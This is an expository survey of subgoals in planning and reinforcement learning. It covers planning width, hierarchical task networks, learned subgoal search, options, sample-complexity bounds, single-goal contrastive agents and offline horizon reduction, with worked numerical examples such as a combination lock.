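*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced a measure, called width, of how hard a problem is before it is divided and how hard the pieces are afterwards. Width depends on how many facts a planner has to keep track of together.

The width of a problem is the smallest w for which a chain of conditions, each with at most w facts, leads from the start to the goal. The first condition must hold at the start. Any shortest plan for one condition must become a shortest plan for the next when the planner adds a suitable action, and any shortest plan for the last condition must also be a shortest plan for the goal.

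*Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which block A is on block B, B is on block C, and the goal is to have C on A. The chain of conditions is holding A, A on the table, holding B, B on the table, holding C while A is clear, and C on A. The fifth condition needs both facts because a planner could hold C just as quickly after stacking B on A, but then it couldn't put C on A with its next move.

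The measure comes with a search method, Iterated Width. In the first round, the planner explores outward from the start and keeps only states that make a fact true for the first time. If that fails, the second round keeps states that make a pair of facts true together for the first time, and so on. With n facts, round i keeps at most about n^i states. For 100 facts, that is about 100 states in the first round and 5,000 in the second, out of as many as 10^30 possible. If the problem has width w, the planner will solve it by round w.

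Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard test problems with several goals into problems with one goal each, which gave them 37,921 problems from 37 domains. Averaged over the domains, Iterated Width could solve 37% of these in its first round and 51% in its second. It solved 34,627 of them within two hours and two gigabytes of memory, compared with 8,762 for ordinary breadth-first search. More than half of the problems come from one domain, Visitall, and all of those can be solved in the first round, which inflates the total. Iterated Width still solved about four in five of the other problems.

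This suggests that much of the difficulty in these test problems comes from having to achieve several goals together. With 100 facts, a problem of width 6 could require searching on the order of 10^12 states, while splitting it into six problems of width 2 would reduce the total to about 60,000. This only works if the planner can combine the six solutions into a solution to the original problem.

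To do this, Lipovetzky and Geffner wrote a second program, Serialized Iterated Width. It searches until it has achieved one more goal than before, then starts a new search from that state. A quick test first rejects states in which the program would clearly have to undo a finished goal. In Sussman's problem, this test rejects "A on B" while B is on the table, and "B on C" while C is on A. The planner continues until C is on the table and B is on C, and then it only has to put A on B.

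The program solved 27 of 30 elevator-scheduling problems, while a standard search with a distance estimate solved 16. In another domain, NoMystery, it solved none of the 20 problems, while the standard search solved six. The program can commit to a state from which it cannot reach the final goal, and it cannot backtrack. *Width-based Algorithms for Classical Planning* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2014) reports that the program solves more problems overall than the standard search but far fewer than LAMA, the planner that uses landmarks.

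Width is hard to calculate in advance. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem has width at most k is PSPACE-complete when k is part of the input, so in general it is as hard as deciding whether the problem has a solution. For any fixed k it is coNP-complete, which is probably easier but still has no known fast method. In practice, people run Iterated Width and see which round succeeds. That round's number can be lower than the true width but not higher.

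### Decompositions that people write

A planner that takes one goal at a time relies on those goals dividing the problem sensibly. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) introduces policy sketches, a more flexible way to specify the division. For a delivery problem, a sketch might contain the rule "while any parcels are undelivered, reach a state with fewer undelivered parcels". The planner has to work out how to reach such a state, but it can reuse the rule for any number of parcels. Bonet and Geffner (2023) develop the theory that connects sketches with width. People can write the rules by hand, and programs developed later can also learn them from a few small problems of the same kind.

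Hierarchical task networks usually leave less for the planner to decide. Their users specify a task, such as "deliver this parcel", and methods that break it into smaller tasks. The planner picks a method for each task until only basic actions remain. If a method fails, it can go back and try another. For the Tower of Hanoi, one method is enough: move the smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the smaller ones onto it. The planner applies the same method to each smaller tower, so it doesn't need to search. It still has to write out 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, because subgoals can't shorten the best solution. A person has already done the difficult part by discovering that the puzzle divides this way.

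Such a planner needs intermediate tasks and has very little freedom to invent them, which helps if people want to control how it does its work. But it can't find a solution, even a short one, unless someone wrote a method that leads to it. Task networks also don't always make planning easy. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that when methods can call themselves and their steps can interleave, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network has a solution.

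### Planners that learn to propose subgoals

In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to propose subgoals for their system, kSubS. The network learns from records of solved problems to predict the state k steps after each state in a solution. They used k = 4 for Rubik's Cube and for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, and k = 3 for INT, a set of problems about proving inequalities.

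At each stage, kSubS takes the most promising state it has found and proposes up to three or four subgoals. It then tries to reach each one within a few moves, at most seven for the cube, and discards any that it can't reach. A second network, the value function, estimates how far each remaining subgoal is from the solution, and the search continues from the best one. So the system can tolerate wrong guesses, as in Korf's calculation, because each wastes only a few moves.

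The examples don't have to be good solutions. For the cube, Czechowski and colleagues made 30 random turns from the solved position and played them backwards, although any cube can be solved in fewer. With the same search budget, kSubS solved significantly more of the 1,000 test problems in each domain than the same search methods did without subgoals. On the cube and INT, the ordinary searches also had a trained network to suggest single moves, which amounts to proposing subgoals one step ahead, so the comparison there mostly shows the benefit of looking several steps ahead.

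Czechowski and colleagues suspected that subgoals helped by reducing the effect of errors in the value function. Suppose the true value rises by 1 with each step towards the solution, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. A planner comparing two states will pick the better one only 59% of the time if they are one step apart, but 83% of the time if they are four steps apart. A planner that evaluates only its subgoals makes fewer and easier comparisons.

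*What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by adding random errors to the value function. Ordinary best-first search solved nearly all the problems when the estimates were good, but its success rate fell to 0% as the errors increased. AdaSubS, a 2023 successor to kSubS that proposes subgoals at several different distances, kept almost the same success rate throughout.

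Zawalski and colleagues also counted every state the search visited, including those on the way to each subgoal. Leaving these out makes a planner with subgoals look more efficient than it is. Czechowski and colleagues had left them out of their Sokoban results because visiting them took less than 1% of the running time. Zawalski and colleagues gave all the methods the same value function and trained the networks on about 500,000 solutions for each type of problem.

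In this fairer comparison, the advantage of subgoals depended on the training data. Planners with subgoals did much better than those without when the Rubik's Cube examples came from four different solving programs, and when the sliding-tile puzzle examples came from two. The gap disappeared when all the examples came from a single source. Zawalski and colleagues explain that different solvers take different numbers of moves from similar positions, so a value function trained on all of them gives inconsistent estimates. Subgoals let the planner skip many of the states where these estimates would mislead it.

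Subgoals also had an advantage when problems had dead ends or many possible actions. INT has long proofs and up to a million possible actions at a single step. But two other systems that used learned subgoals, HIPS and HIPS-ε, generally failed to solve the problems within a reasonable budget. A team with consistent training data and a reliable value function should try an ordinary search first, at least on puzzles like these.

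## Estimate what subgoals save in reinforcement learning

For an agent that learns by trial and error, subgoals can save millions of attempts or none, depending on how well the agent would explore without them.

### A combination lock

For example, an agent might face a lock with 20 states in a row and two actions in each state. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is right in each state, and it gets no reward until it opens the lock with 20 right actions in a row.

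Let E(n) be the average number of steps that an agent acting at random needs to get n right actions in a row. It needs an average of E(n − 1) steps to get n − 1 in a row. It then takes one more step, which half the time is wrong and sends it back to the start. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + E(n)/2. Since E(0) = 0, this gives E(n) = 2^(n + 1) − 2, or 2,097,150 steps for the whole lock (n = 20).

Suppose the designer adds a subgoal after every five states. When the agent reaches one, it stores the actions that led there from the start. After each later mistake, it replays them and resumes guessing from the subgoal. Guessing five right actions in a row takes 62 steps on average, so the four stretches take 248 steps of guessing. Each stretch involves 31 failed tries on average, because one try in 32 succeeds. After each failure, the agent replays 5 steps in the second stretch, 10 in the third and 15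 in the fourth, which adds 31 × (5 + 10 + 15) = 930 steps and brings the total to 1,178.

A flat agent can do better than this by remembering which action failed in each state. If one action is wrong, the other must be right, so the agent makes at most one mistake per state. In the worst case, it takes 20 wrong steps, 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 steps to get back to where it was, and 20 steps forward, for a total of 230. If it guesses right half the time, the average is 125 steps.

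| Agent | Steps to open the lock |
|---|---|
| Random actions, no subgoals | 2,097,150 on average |
| Random actions, one subgoal halfway | 14,322 on average |
| Random actions, subgoal every five states | 1,178 on average |
| Random actions, subgoal at every state | 230 on average |
| No subgoals, remembers failed actions | 125 on average, 230 at most |

As in search, how much subgoals save depends on which agents are compared. In one comparison, three subgoals made learning almost 1,800 times faster, but in another, an agent with three subgoals was nine times slower than one with none. If both agents remember their failures, the subgoals make no difference.

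The flat agent's method works because the agent can recognise each state and an action always has the same result in a given state. If the right action sometimes failed by chance, the agent would have to try each action several times. A robot that never sees exactly the same camera image twice would get little use from a table of failed actions. It would have to generalise from similar situations, and an easier, nearby target could still help with that.

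### Three designs for a hierarchical agent

Hinton and Peter Dayan introduced feudal reinforcement learning, one of the first designs for a learning agent with subgoals, in 1992. Each level of the agent sets a task for the level below, and the lowest level acts on the world. A lower level has no access to the goals of the levels above, and it earns its reward for completing its task even if the task turns out to be useless for the final goal. It can therefore learn how to do things before the upper level has learned which things are worth doing. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (2024) credits Dayan and Hinton with the goal-conditioned form of hierarchical learning.

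Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh proposed a more general design in 1999. An *option* consists of a set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy the agent follows while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. "Leave by the north door" could be an option that starts anywhere in a room and stops at the door. "Walk forward for ten steps" is also an option, even though it doesn't aim at a particular state, so an agent can have options without subgoals.

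Choosing an option is a decision that lasts several steps, so the equation for the value of a state has to change. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, use the standard version. For an option o that starts in state s and runs for k steps:

R(s, o) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k − 1)r_k

T(s, o, s′) = Σ over t of γ^t × probability that o stops in s′ after t steps

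V(s) = max over o of [R(s, o) + Σ T(s, o, s′) V(s′)]

R is the discounted reward the agent collects while the option runs. T combines the probability of each end state with the discount for the time taken, so no separate γ appears in the last line. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, and for such options the equations reduce to the earlier one.

In the lock, suppose γ is 0.9, opening it earns a reward of 1, and the agent already has four options that each make five right moves. The last option has R = 0.9^4 = 0.66, and each of the others has T = 0.9^5 = 0.59. The value of the start is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.66, or about 0.135, the same as the 0.9^19 it has with single actions. The options let the agent calculate the best policy's value faster without changing that value. If all the values start at zero, each round of the calculation updates the value one decision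 further back from the reward, so the start gets its correct value after 20 rounds with single actions and after four with options.

*Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, 2023) describes a two-level goal-conditioned agent that finds its way through a maze of rooms. The upper level takes the current room as input and selects an exit. The lower level takes the agent's position in the room and the chosen exit as input, and selects single moves until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time. The upper level then selects again. The lower level uses one policy for every subgoal, so a neural network trained to reach some exits may be able to reach others.

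### What a hierarchy can save

The lock example shows how subgoals reduce the exploration an agent needs. An agent that already has good options can also explore further by choosing among them at random, since ten random options may take it through several rooms, while ten random steps may leave it near where it started.

Subgoals can also save data by letting the agent assign credit over fewer decisions. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that the upper level's need for data is proportional to the number of options divided by (1 − γ^n)³, where each option lasts n steps. With γ = 0.99 and the same number of options, single actions would need about 870 times as much data as ten-step options. But the saving disappears if the agent needs a separate option for every possible sequence of ten actions. With four actions, that would be 4^10, or over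 a million options, and the extra choices would outweigh the shorter horizon. The upper level therefore saves data only if it can ignore most of the action sequences available to the lower level.

A hierarchy can also make policies simpler. A maze of 16 identical rooms, each with 25 cells and four exits, has 400 states, so a flat policy needs a table with 400 rows. In a two-level agent, the lower level needs 25 × 4 = 100 rows, one for each combination of cell and exit, and the upper level needs 16. But if every room has a different layout, the lower level needs 1,600 rows, and the hierarchy is more complicated than the flat policy.

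So the simpler policy depends on reuse, and the agent can also reuse what it learned in later tasks. If a new maze is built from the same kind of room, the agent can keep its lower level and learn only the 16 rows of the upper one. A flat agent would have to relearn most of its table.

### What a hierarchy can cost

A hierarchy can exclude the best policy. Thomas Dietterich analysed this problem in his work on MAXQ, a method from around 2000 that divides a task into subtasks and learns a value function for each. He distinguished a *hierarchically optimal* policy, the best that the hierarchy allows, from a *recursively optimal* one, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

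Suppose an agent has the subtask "leave the room by a door". The west door is three steps from the agent and ten from the final goal. The east door is five steps from the agent and four from the goal. A gap in the wall is two steps from the agent and three from the goal, but no subtask uses it.

| Policy | Way out | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | West door | 13 |
| Hierarchically optimal | East door | 9 |
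| Best without the hierarchy | Gap in the wall | 5 |

The recursively optimal agent takes the west door because that completes the subtask soonest. Its designer could fix this by making each door a separate subtask, so the upper level can choose between them. To get the agent through the gap, the designer could let the upper level pick single actions as well as subtasks, as Jinnai and colleagues do with options. Both remedies give the upper level more choices, which makes its learning problem harder.

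Even a small loss can matter if the agent runs for long enough. Regret is the reward that an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates a 2017 theorem by Ronan Fruit and Alessandro Lazaric for agents that choose among fixed options:

regret in the original task = regret in the shorter task of choosing options + T × (value of best policy − value of best policy using only the options)

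Here T is the number of steps, and the values are average rewards per step. Suppose a flat agent's regret is 50√T. An agent with options learns faster, with a regret of 10√T in the shorter task, but its options reduce its reward by 0.01 per step. The agent with options is ahead for the first 16 million steps and behind after that. So a hierarchy that excludes the best policy may still be a good choice for an agent with little time to learn. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) described the same tradeoff, in which hierarchical solutions are often slightly worse but can save a good deal of time and memory.

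The upper level can also pick subgoals that the lower level cannot reach in the time available. This will happen often if it may pick any state, and neither level learns much from the failure. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this by only allowing subgoals within k steps of the current state.

Finally, the upper level has to learn while the lower level is still changing. Early in training, the agent may pick the east door and fail to reach it nine times out of ten. The upper level will then learn to avoid the east door, even though the door would be the best choice for an agent that could walk properly. Several early designs avoided the problem by training one level at a time. Robert and colleagues let the upper level learn only from attempts in which the lower level reached its subgoal. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*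 (2018) trains both levels at once and reuses old experience, so it has to relabel the old subgoals to suit the current lower level.

Training the lower level more may not solve this problem. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, imagine a subtask with two end states, one worth 1 and the other 0.99. A lower level that always goes to the second is nearly optimal for the subtask, but it takes the upper level to the wrong place every time. They prove that their method learns efficiently if nearly optimal lower-level policies also end up in nearly the same places with nearly the same reward. In every example they know of that meets their conditions, the best policy for each subtask reaches a single end state with certainty.

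### Flat agents can explore efficiently

Flat agents can explore efficiently in more than simple puzzles like the lock. R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, does so in any finite Markov decision process. It assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough in a given state leads to the highest possible reward, and it plans accordingly, so it keeps heading for whatever it hasn't tried enough. The agent then either collects that reward or learns something. The agent that remembers failed actions in the lock uses a simple version of the same idea.

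The experience such an agent needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best possible rate for the hardest problems of a given size is about SAH³/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the horizon, and ε how far below the best policy the agent may fall.

This result limits how fast the number of steps grows with the number of states, but the number can still be large. For the lock with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 32 million, which is more than random guessing needs, because the formula has to cover problems in which actions have random results. With 40 states it gives about 500 million, while random guessing takes about 2.2 trillion steps. The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of objects, as in the Tower of Hanoi, and then a polynomial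 in S is exponential in the number of objects. Still, the result refutes the claim that an agent without subgoals must explore by luck.

### When a hierarchy needs less experience

Robert and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of episodes that a two-level agent needs in the worst case. They compare it with the known bound for flat agents, which is proportional to SAH². For a two-level agent, the bound is proportional to the larger of two numbers, one for each level:

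- lower level: (states it distinguishes) × (subgoals) × (actions) × (its horizon)²
- upper level: (states it distinguishes) × (subgoals) × (its horizon)²

The table applies these formulas to the 16-room maze, where the hierarchy divides the 80-step horizon into eight subgoals of ten steps each. The last row treats the final goal as the only subgoal, which is always possible.

| Agent | Lower level | Upper level | Larger number |
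|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | | | 10,240,000 |
| Two levels, identical rooms | 40,000 | 4,096 | 40,000 |
| Two levels, all rooms different | 640,000 | 4,096 | 640,000 |
| Two levels, final goal only | 10,240,000 | 1 at most per state | 10,240,000 |

The best decompositions split the work fairly evenly between the two levels, because the harder level determines the total. They also use few subgoals, because adding more makes both levels harder. The ratios in the table compare the least that each kind of agent could need. They are not predictions, because it isn't known whether any hierarchical algorithm can reach its bound. Robert and colleagues recommend the formula as a sanity check on a proposed decomposition.

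Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger comparison for tasks in which the only reward comes from reaching the goal. They prove an upper bound on the regret of an actual hierarchical algorithm and compare it with a lower bound for every flat one. Provided that the hierarchy doesn't exclude the best policy and its subgoals are reliably reachable, their algorithm should win when

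(kinds of room) × (states in the largest room, counting exits) × (most exits in a room) < states in the whole task

With identical rooms, the left side is 1 × 29 × 4 = 116, well below 400. With four kinds of room, it is 464, so the advantage is no longer guaranteed.

Robert and colleagues' formula still gives the hierarchy an advantage when all the rooms are different, because it squares the horizon, and ten squared is much less than 80 squared. In Drappo and colleagues' comparison, the horizons of the two levels multiply to roughly the horizon of the original task, so the horizons cancel out and only the saving from repeated rooms remains. The lock fits this pattern, because its correct actions follow no repeated sequence and subgoals gave no advantage over a good flat explorer.

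*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that an agent can learn faster when parts of a task repeat. According to a referee report published by NeurIPS, the paper's bound favours decomposition when the parts are all small or when there are only a few distinct kinds. However, Jonsson and colleagues point out that the algorithm with this guarantee doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. An agent that knows the rooms are the same can apply what it learns in one room to all the others, even if it never treats a door as a subgoal. Some of the speedup that people attribute to subgoals may therefore come from the designer's knowledge of the task.

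The newest result also relies on repetition. Jonsson and colleagues assume that every subtask follows the same rules of movement, and that the agent knows how the task divides into subtasks. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, the upper bound on the number of episodes their two-level algorithm needs is smaller than the flat algorithm's by a factor equal to the number of rooms. With more general rewards, the two-level bound is better only if the number of rooms exceeds the square of the lower level's horizon, so it is worse in the 16-room maze with a lower horizon of ten. Both algorithms may need far fewer episodes than these bounds. In small mazes, the two-level algorithm found a good policy sooner than the flat one but took longer to confirm that the policy was good.

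### Finding the subgoals

Robert, Drappo, Jonsson and their colleagues all start with subgoals that somebody has supplied. A NeurIPS referee objected that agents generally don't have this information in practice. The theory therefore supports giving an agent good subgoals much more than it supports Hinton's claim that an agent needs to be able to create them.

Finding the best subgoals can be very hard. Jinnai and colleagues asked for the smallest set of options that lets a planner compute the values of all states within a given number of rounds. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can always solve it unless P = NP, even when actions have no random effects. The proof treats choosing options as covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. An option that leads from some state straight to the goal covers the states near its starting point by speeding up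 the calculation of their values. The smallest set of options then corresponds to the fewest starting points that cover every state.

Approximate answers are hard to find too. When actions have no random effects, a fast method can find a set of options at most about log n times as large as the smallest, where n measures the size of the problem. No fast method can do substantially better unless P = NP. When actions have random effects, the best possible guarantee is not much better than including every candidate option. These results concern planning with a known model, and Jinnai and colleagues note that options that help a planner may not help a learner. An agent can also benefit from subgoals that are far from the best, as in the lock, where any evenly spaced states would have worked.

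Agents that learn subgoals can waste effort on useless ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) considers tasks in which reaching some subgoals makes others possible, such as getting wood before making a tool. Under its assumptions about how n subgoals depend on each other, the training an agent needs grows at least as fast as n² if it picks subgoals to practise at random. If the agent works out which subgoals lead to the final one and practises only those, the training needed grows no faster than (log n)². With 100 subgoals, n² is 10,000 and (log₂ n)² is about 44, though constant factors could change the comparison.

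Finding subgoals may also take more computation than they save. Jinnai and colleagues recommend using their approximation methods to evaluate simpler ways of choosing options, because the methods themselves take more computation than solving the original task. An agent with only one task may do better to solve it directly, but the search can be worthwhile if the agent reuses the subgoals on many similar tasks.

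## Compare agents trained with and without subgoals

Formulas for how much subgoals help a learner mostly describe worst cases, so they can't be used to predict how well a real agent will do. Researchers can also train agents with and without subgoals on the same tasks and compare them. Agents without subgoals win easily in some of these experiments and fail completely in others. The outcome depends on who collects the data, the kind of task, and which agent without subgoals the researchers choose for the comparison.

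### Two early results

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Each network chose around 20,000 actions in a typical 45-minute game. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it had expected such a long horizon to require something new, like hierarchical reinforcement learning. But a flat policy and a standard learning algorithm were enough, given the equivalent of 180 years of play per day.

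OpenAI Five learned from wins and losses, but its designers also rewarded it for things like collecting gold and killing opponents, which partly filled the role that subgoals might have played. A flat network may also form subgoals internally without anyone designing it to. The result is therefore evidence only that an agent can handle a long task without a built-in level for choosing subgoals.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the claimed benefits of hierarchy separately on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. Most of the benefit came from better exploration, and much less came from making a good policy easier to learn. They then designed simpler exploration techniques that performed about as well as full hierarchical learning. Four of the six researchers had published a hierarchical method the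 year before, so they had no obvious reason to play hierarchy down. However, hierarchy inspired the simpler techniques, so the idea of subgoals still contributed something.

### An agent with one hard goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, went further. Their agent gets one observation of the state it has to reach, such as a block in a bin. It gets no reward, even for success, and no demonstrations or easier goals. The method is a small change to contrastive reinforcement learning, which Benjamin Eysenbach and others introduced in 2022. It has two parts, a critic that judges actions and an actor that chooses them, and training repeats three steps:

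1. The agent attempts the hard goal and stores every state and action in its memory.
2. The critic takes a state and action from memory, together with one state that came later in the same attempt and some that didn't. It learns to pick out the one that did.
3. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to lead to a given goal.

To do this, the critic turns the state s and action a into a list of numbers, or vector, φ(s, a), and a possible later state x into another vector, ψ(x). The score for the pair is φ(s, a)·ψ(x), the sum of the products of their matching entries. If x₁ is the true later state among N candidates, training increases

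log [ e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(x₁)) / Σⱼ e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(xⱼ)) ]

where the sum runs over all N candidates. With four candidates, the fraction is 0.25 if they all score the same, and rises to 0.71 if the true one scores 2 and the others 0. After ideal training, the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to reach x after this action than it is in general. A score of 2 means about seven times as likely.

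Earlier contrastive agents practised on goals that a person had chosen, ranging from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues had their agent always attempt the hard goal and changed nothing else. They expected this to work badly, for two reasons. Until the agent reaches the goal, the critic has no data on reaching it, so its scores for that goal should be meaningless. The method also includes nothing designed to make the agent explore.

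The experiments tested the agent on three robot-arm tasks and one maze. They also measured how often an agent taking random actions succeeded.

| Task | Attempts before first success, average of five runs | Random attempts, none successful |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 600,000 |
| Put a block in a bin | 9,329 | 600,000 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 | 600,000 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 11,724 | 400,000 |

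The random attempts add up to 75 million steps on each robot task and 40 million in the maze. If 600,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate is very probably below 1 in 200,000, so the agent did far better than chance. Before it ever succeeded, it learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. It also learned useless things, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over.

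The single-goal agent did considerably better on all four tasks than an agent trained by the same method with the human-chosen range of goals. The comparison is fair in that only the goals differ. But the multi-goal agent attempted the easier goals separately and in random order, rather than as steps towards the hard goal, so the result is stronger evidence against this way of practising than against subgoals in general.

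Liu and colleagues also tried RIS, an older method that proposes subgoals halfway to the goal and uses them in training. It reached the goal only in the spiral maze, the simplest task. However, RIS also learns its values differently, so its subgoals may not be why it failed on the other tasks. Three flat agents trained with SAC, another older method, did worse than RIS. They rarely reached the goal on any task, even though one of them was rewarded for every bit of progress.

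The title also needs a qualification, because the agent attempts only one goal in the world but its actor trains on many in step 3, using states from memory as targets. When Liu and colleagues trained the actor on the hard goal alone, the agent performed worse. So the agent still benefits from learning to reach other states, though nobody has to choose them.

### How it explores

Liu and colleagues could not explain why their method worked. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues gave an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (October 2025). The agent heads for states whose vectors are similar to the goal's. At first almost all the vectors are alike, so almost every state resembles the goal. The critic has to tell the visited states apart. The part of their vectors that they all share with the goal's doesn't help with this, so training removes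 it.

For example, suppose the goal's vector is (0, 0, 1), and two visited states start with vectors of roughly (0.1, 0, 1) and (−0.1, 0, 1). Both have a similarity of about 1 to the goal. The critic separates the two states best by moving their vectors towards (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), which lowers their similarity to the goal towards 0. The vectors of unvisited states are still similar to the goal's, so the agent goes to those states next.

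Once the agent reaches the goal, the states on the successful path rise in similarity to the goal because they led to it. This leaves a trail for the agent to follow next time. Bastankhah and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that similarity to the goal falls in areas without it. They observed the trail in experiments but did not prove that it forms.

They also tested the explanation by changing the vectors directly. When they gave a patch of states in a four-room maze the same vector as the goal, the agent kept going to the patch, and often detoured there even when it later reached the real goal. When they gave all the states in one room the opposite vector, the agent found routes that avoided that room.

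To find out whether the effect depends on neural networks, they built a version without one and tested it on the Tower of Hanoi. This version stores 16 numbers for each state and has access to the result of each move, but it has no rewards or subgoals. On the three-disc puzzle, as the theory predicts, the states the agent had visited most were the least similar to the goal before it reached the goal and the most similar afterwards. The results were much the same with four and five discs.

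Bastankhah and colleagues then replaced the vectors with a table that holds one similarity score for each pair of states. For three discs, the table has 27 × 27 = 729 numbers, compared with 27 × 16 = 432 for the vectors. With the table, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. Presumably this is because changing one entry in the table affects only that pair, while changing a state's vector changes its similarity to every other state, including a goal the agent has never seen.

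The process resembles R-MAX, a flat explorer that assumes the highest reward for anything it hasn't tried enough. Both would have to search every state in the worst case, but the process seems to waste less effort in practice. In a maze where one room contained random noise, the single-goal agent visited 36% of the cells, while an agent with a novelty bonus visited 91% but reached the goal less often. No one has yet proved how much experience the method needs.

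Bastankhah and colleagues describe the process as "a curriculum of subgoals", but it's debatable whether the goal-like states are subgoals. Someone looking for a lost key goes into the kitchen because the key might be there, not because the kitchen is on the way to it. The agent treats goal-like states the same way. The experiments are good evidence that a designer doesn't have to supply subgoals or a level that chooses them, but much weaker evidence that the agent never aims at anything along the way.

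This may also be why practising on easier goals did harm. In the four-room maze, an agent that picked its goals at random didn't push the vectors of visited states far enough from the goal's vector. It often got stuck in small areas that still looked slightly promising.

### Learning from a billion recorded steps

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of behaviour and can't explore while it trains. If subgoals help such an agent, they must do so in some way other than improving its exploration.

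Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether flat agents could solve hard tasks offline if they had enough data. In one task, a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes. In two others, it had to solve Lights Out, a puzzle about switching lights off, with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid had to get through a giant maze. The data came from scripted robots that moved cubes, pressed buttons and wandered through the maze at random. There were up to a billion recorded steps for each task, 1,000 times as many as usual.

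None of the four flat methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving well below 100%, no matter how much data Park and colleagues added. One of the four methods was contrastive reinforcement learning, which was also used to train the single-goal agent.

The data do not seem to be the problem, because the same flat methods generally did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts. Park and colleagues also tried one of the methods with a network 35 times larger, which had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. It did better on some tasks but still couldn't arrange the eight cubes. They also tried other kinds of network, larger batches of data and longer training, but none of these helped consistently across the tasks.

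They blame the long horizon, which causes two separate problems. The first is in learning values. An agent usually estimates the value of a state from the next reward and its own estimate for the next state:

target = r₁ + γV(s₁)

Any error in V(s₁) therefore passes back to the state before, and then to the one before that. An n-step return reduces the number of links in this chain by using n recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate:

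target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n − 1)r_n + γ^n V(s_n)

In a combination lock with 512 states, information about the reward passes through 512 estimates with one-step targets, but only eight with 64-step targets. If each estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error at the start would be 5.12 with one-step targets and 0.08 with 64-step targets. Park and colleagues trained agents on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the 64-step agent's. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, even though both agents' estimates matched their targets about equally well.

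N-step returns don't involve any subgoals. The agent still picks single actions for the final goal, and only the way it learns values changes.

The second problem is in learning the policy. Even with perfect values, a flat policy has to work out how the best action depends on a distant goal, which may depend on the layout of the whole maze. Splitting the policy into two levels makes each part simpler. Park and colleagues tested the two remedies separately and together:

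| Comparison | What changes | Subgoals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC with and without n-step returns | How the agent learns values | No | Much better on many tasks |
| Imitation with and without an upper level | How the agent chooses actions | Yes | Much better, but on different tasks |
| SHARSA and all the others | Both | Yes | Only SHARSA gets non-trivial results on all four |

The middle row is the best evidence that subgoals help. Both agents imitate recorded behaviour, and the main difference is that one first predicts a state some steps ahead and then acts to reach it. With the eight cubes, Park and colleagues struggled to get any successes without a level that chooses subgoals.

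SHARSA combines the two remedies. Its upper level proposes several subgoals by imitating the data and keeps the one with the highest value, estimated using n-step returns. Its lower level then imitates recorded actions that led to such a state. "Non-trivial" means only a success rate above zero for most of the test goals, and no method mastered all four tasks. SHARSA also assumes that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are close to the best way of getting from one point to another, although one version relaxes this somewhat.

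Someone who compared SHARSA only with ordinary SAC+BC might credit subgoals with the whole difference. A flat agent could be the simpler choice on tasks where n-step returns already produce most of the gain.

### How many subgoals help

Two papers from 2026 examine how many subgoals an offline agent should use. Both compare their methods with HIQL, a hierarchical agent from 2023 that picks one nearby subgoal at a time.

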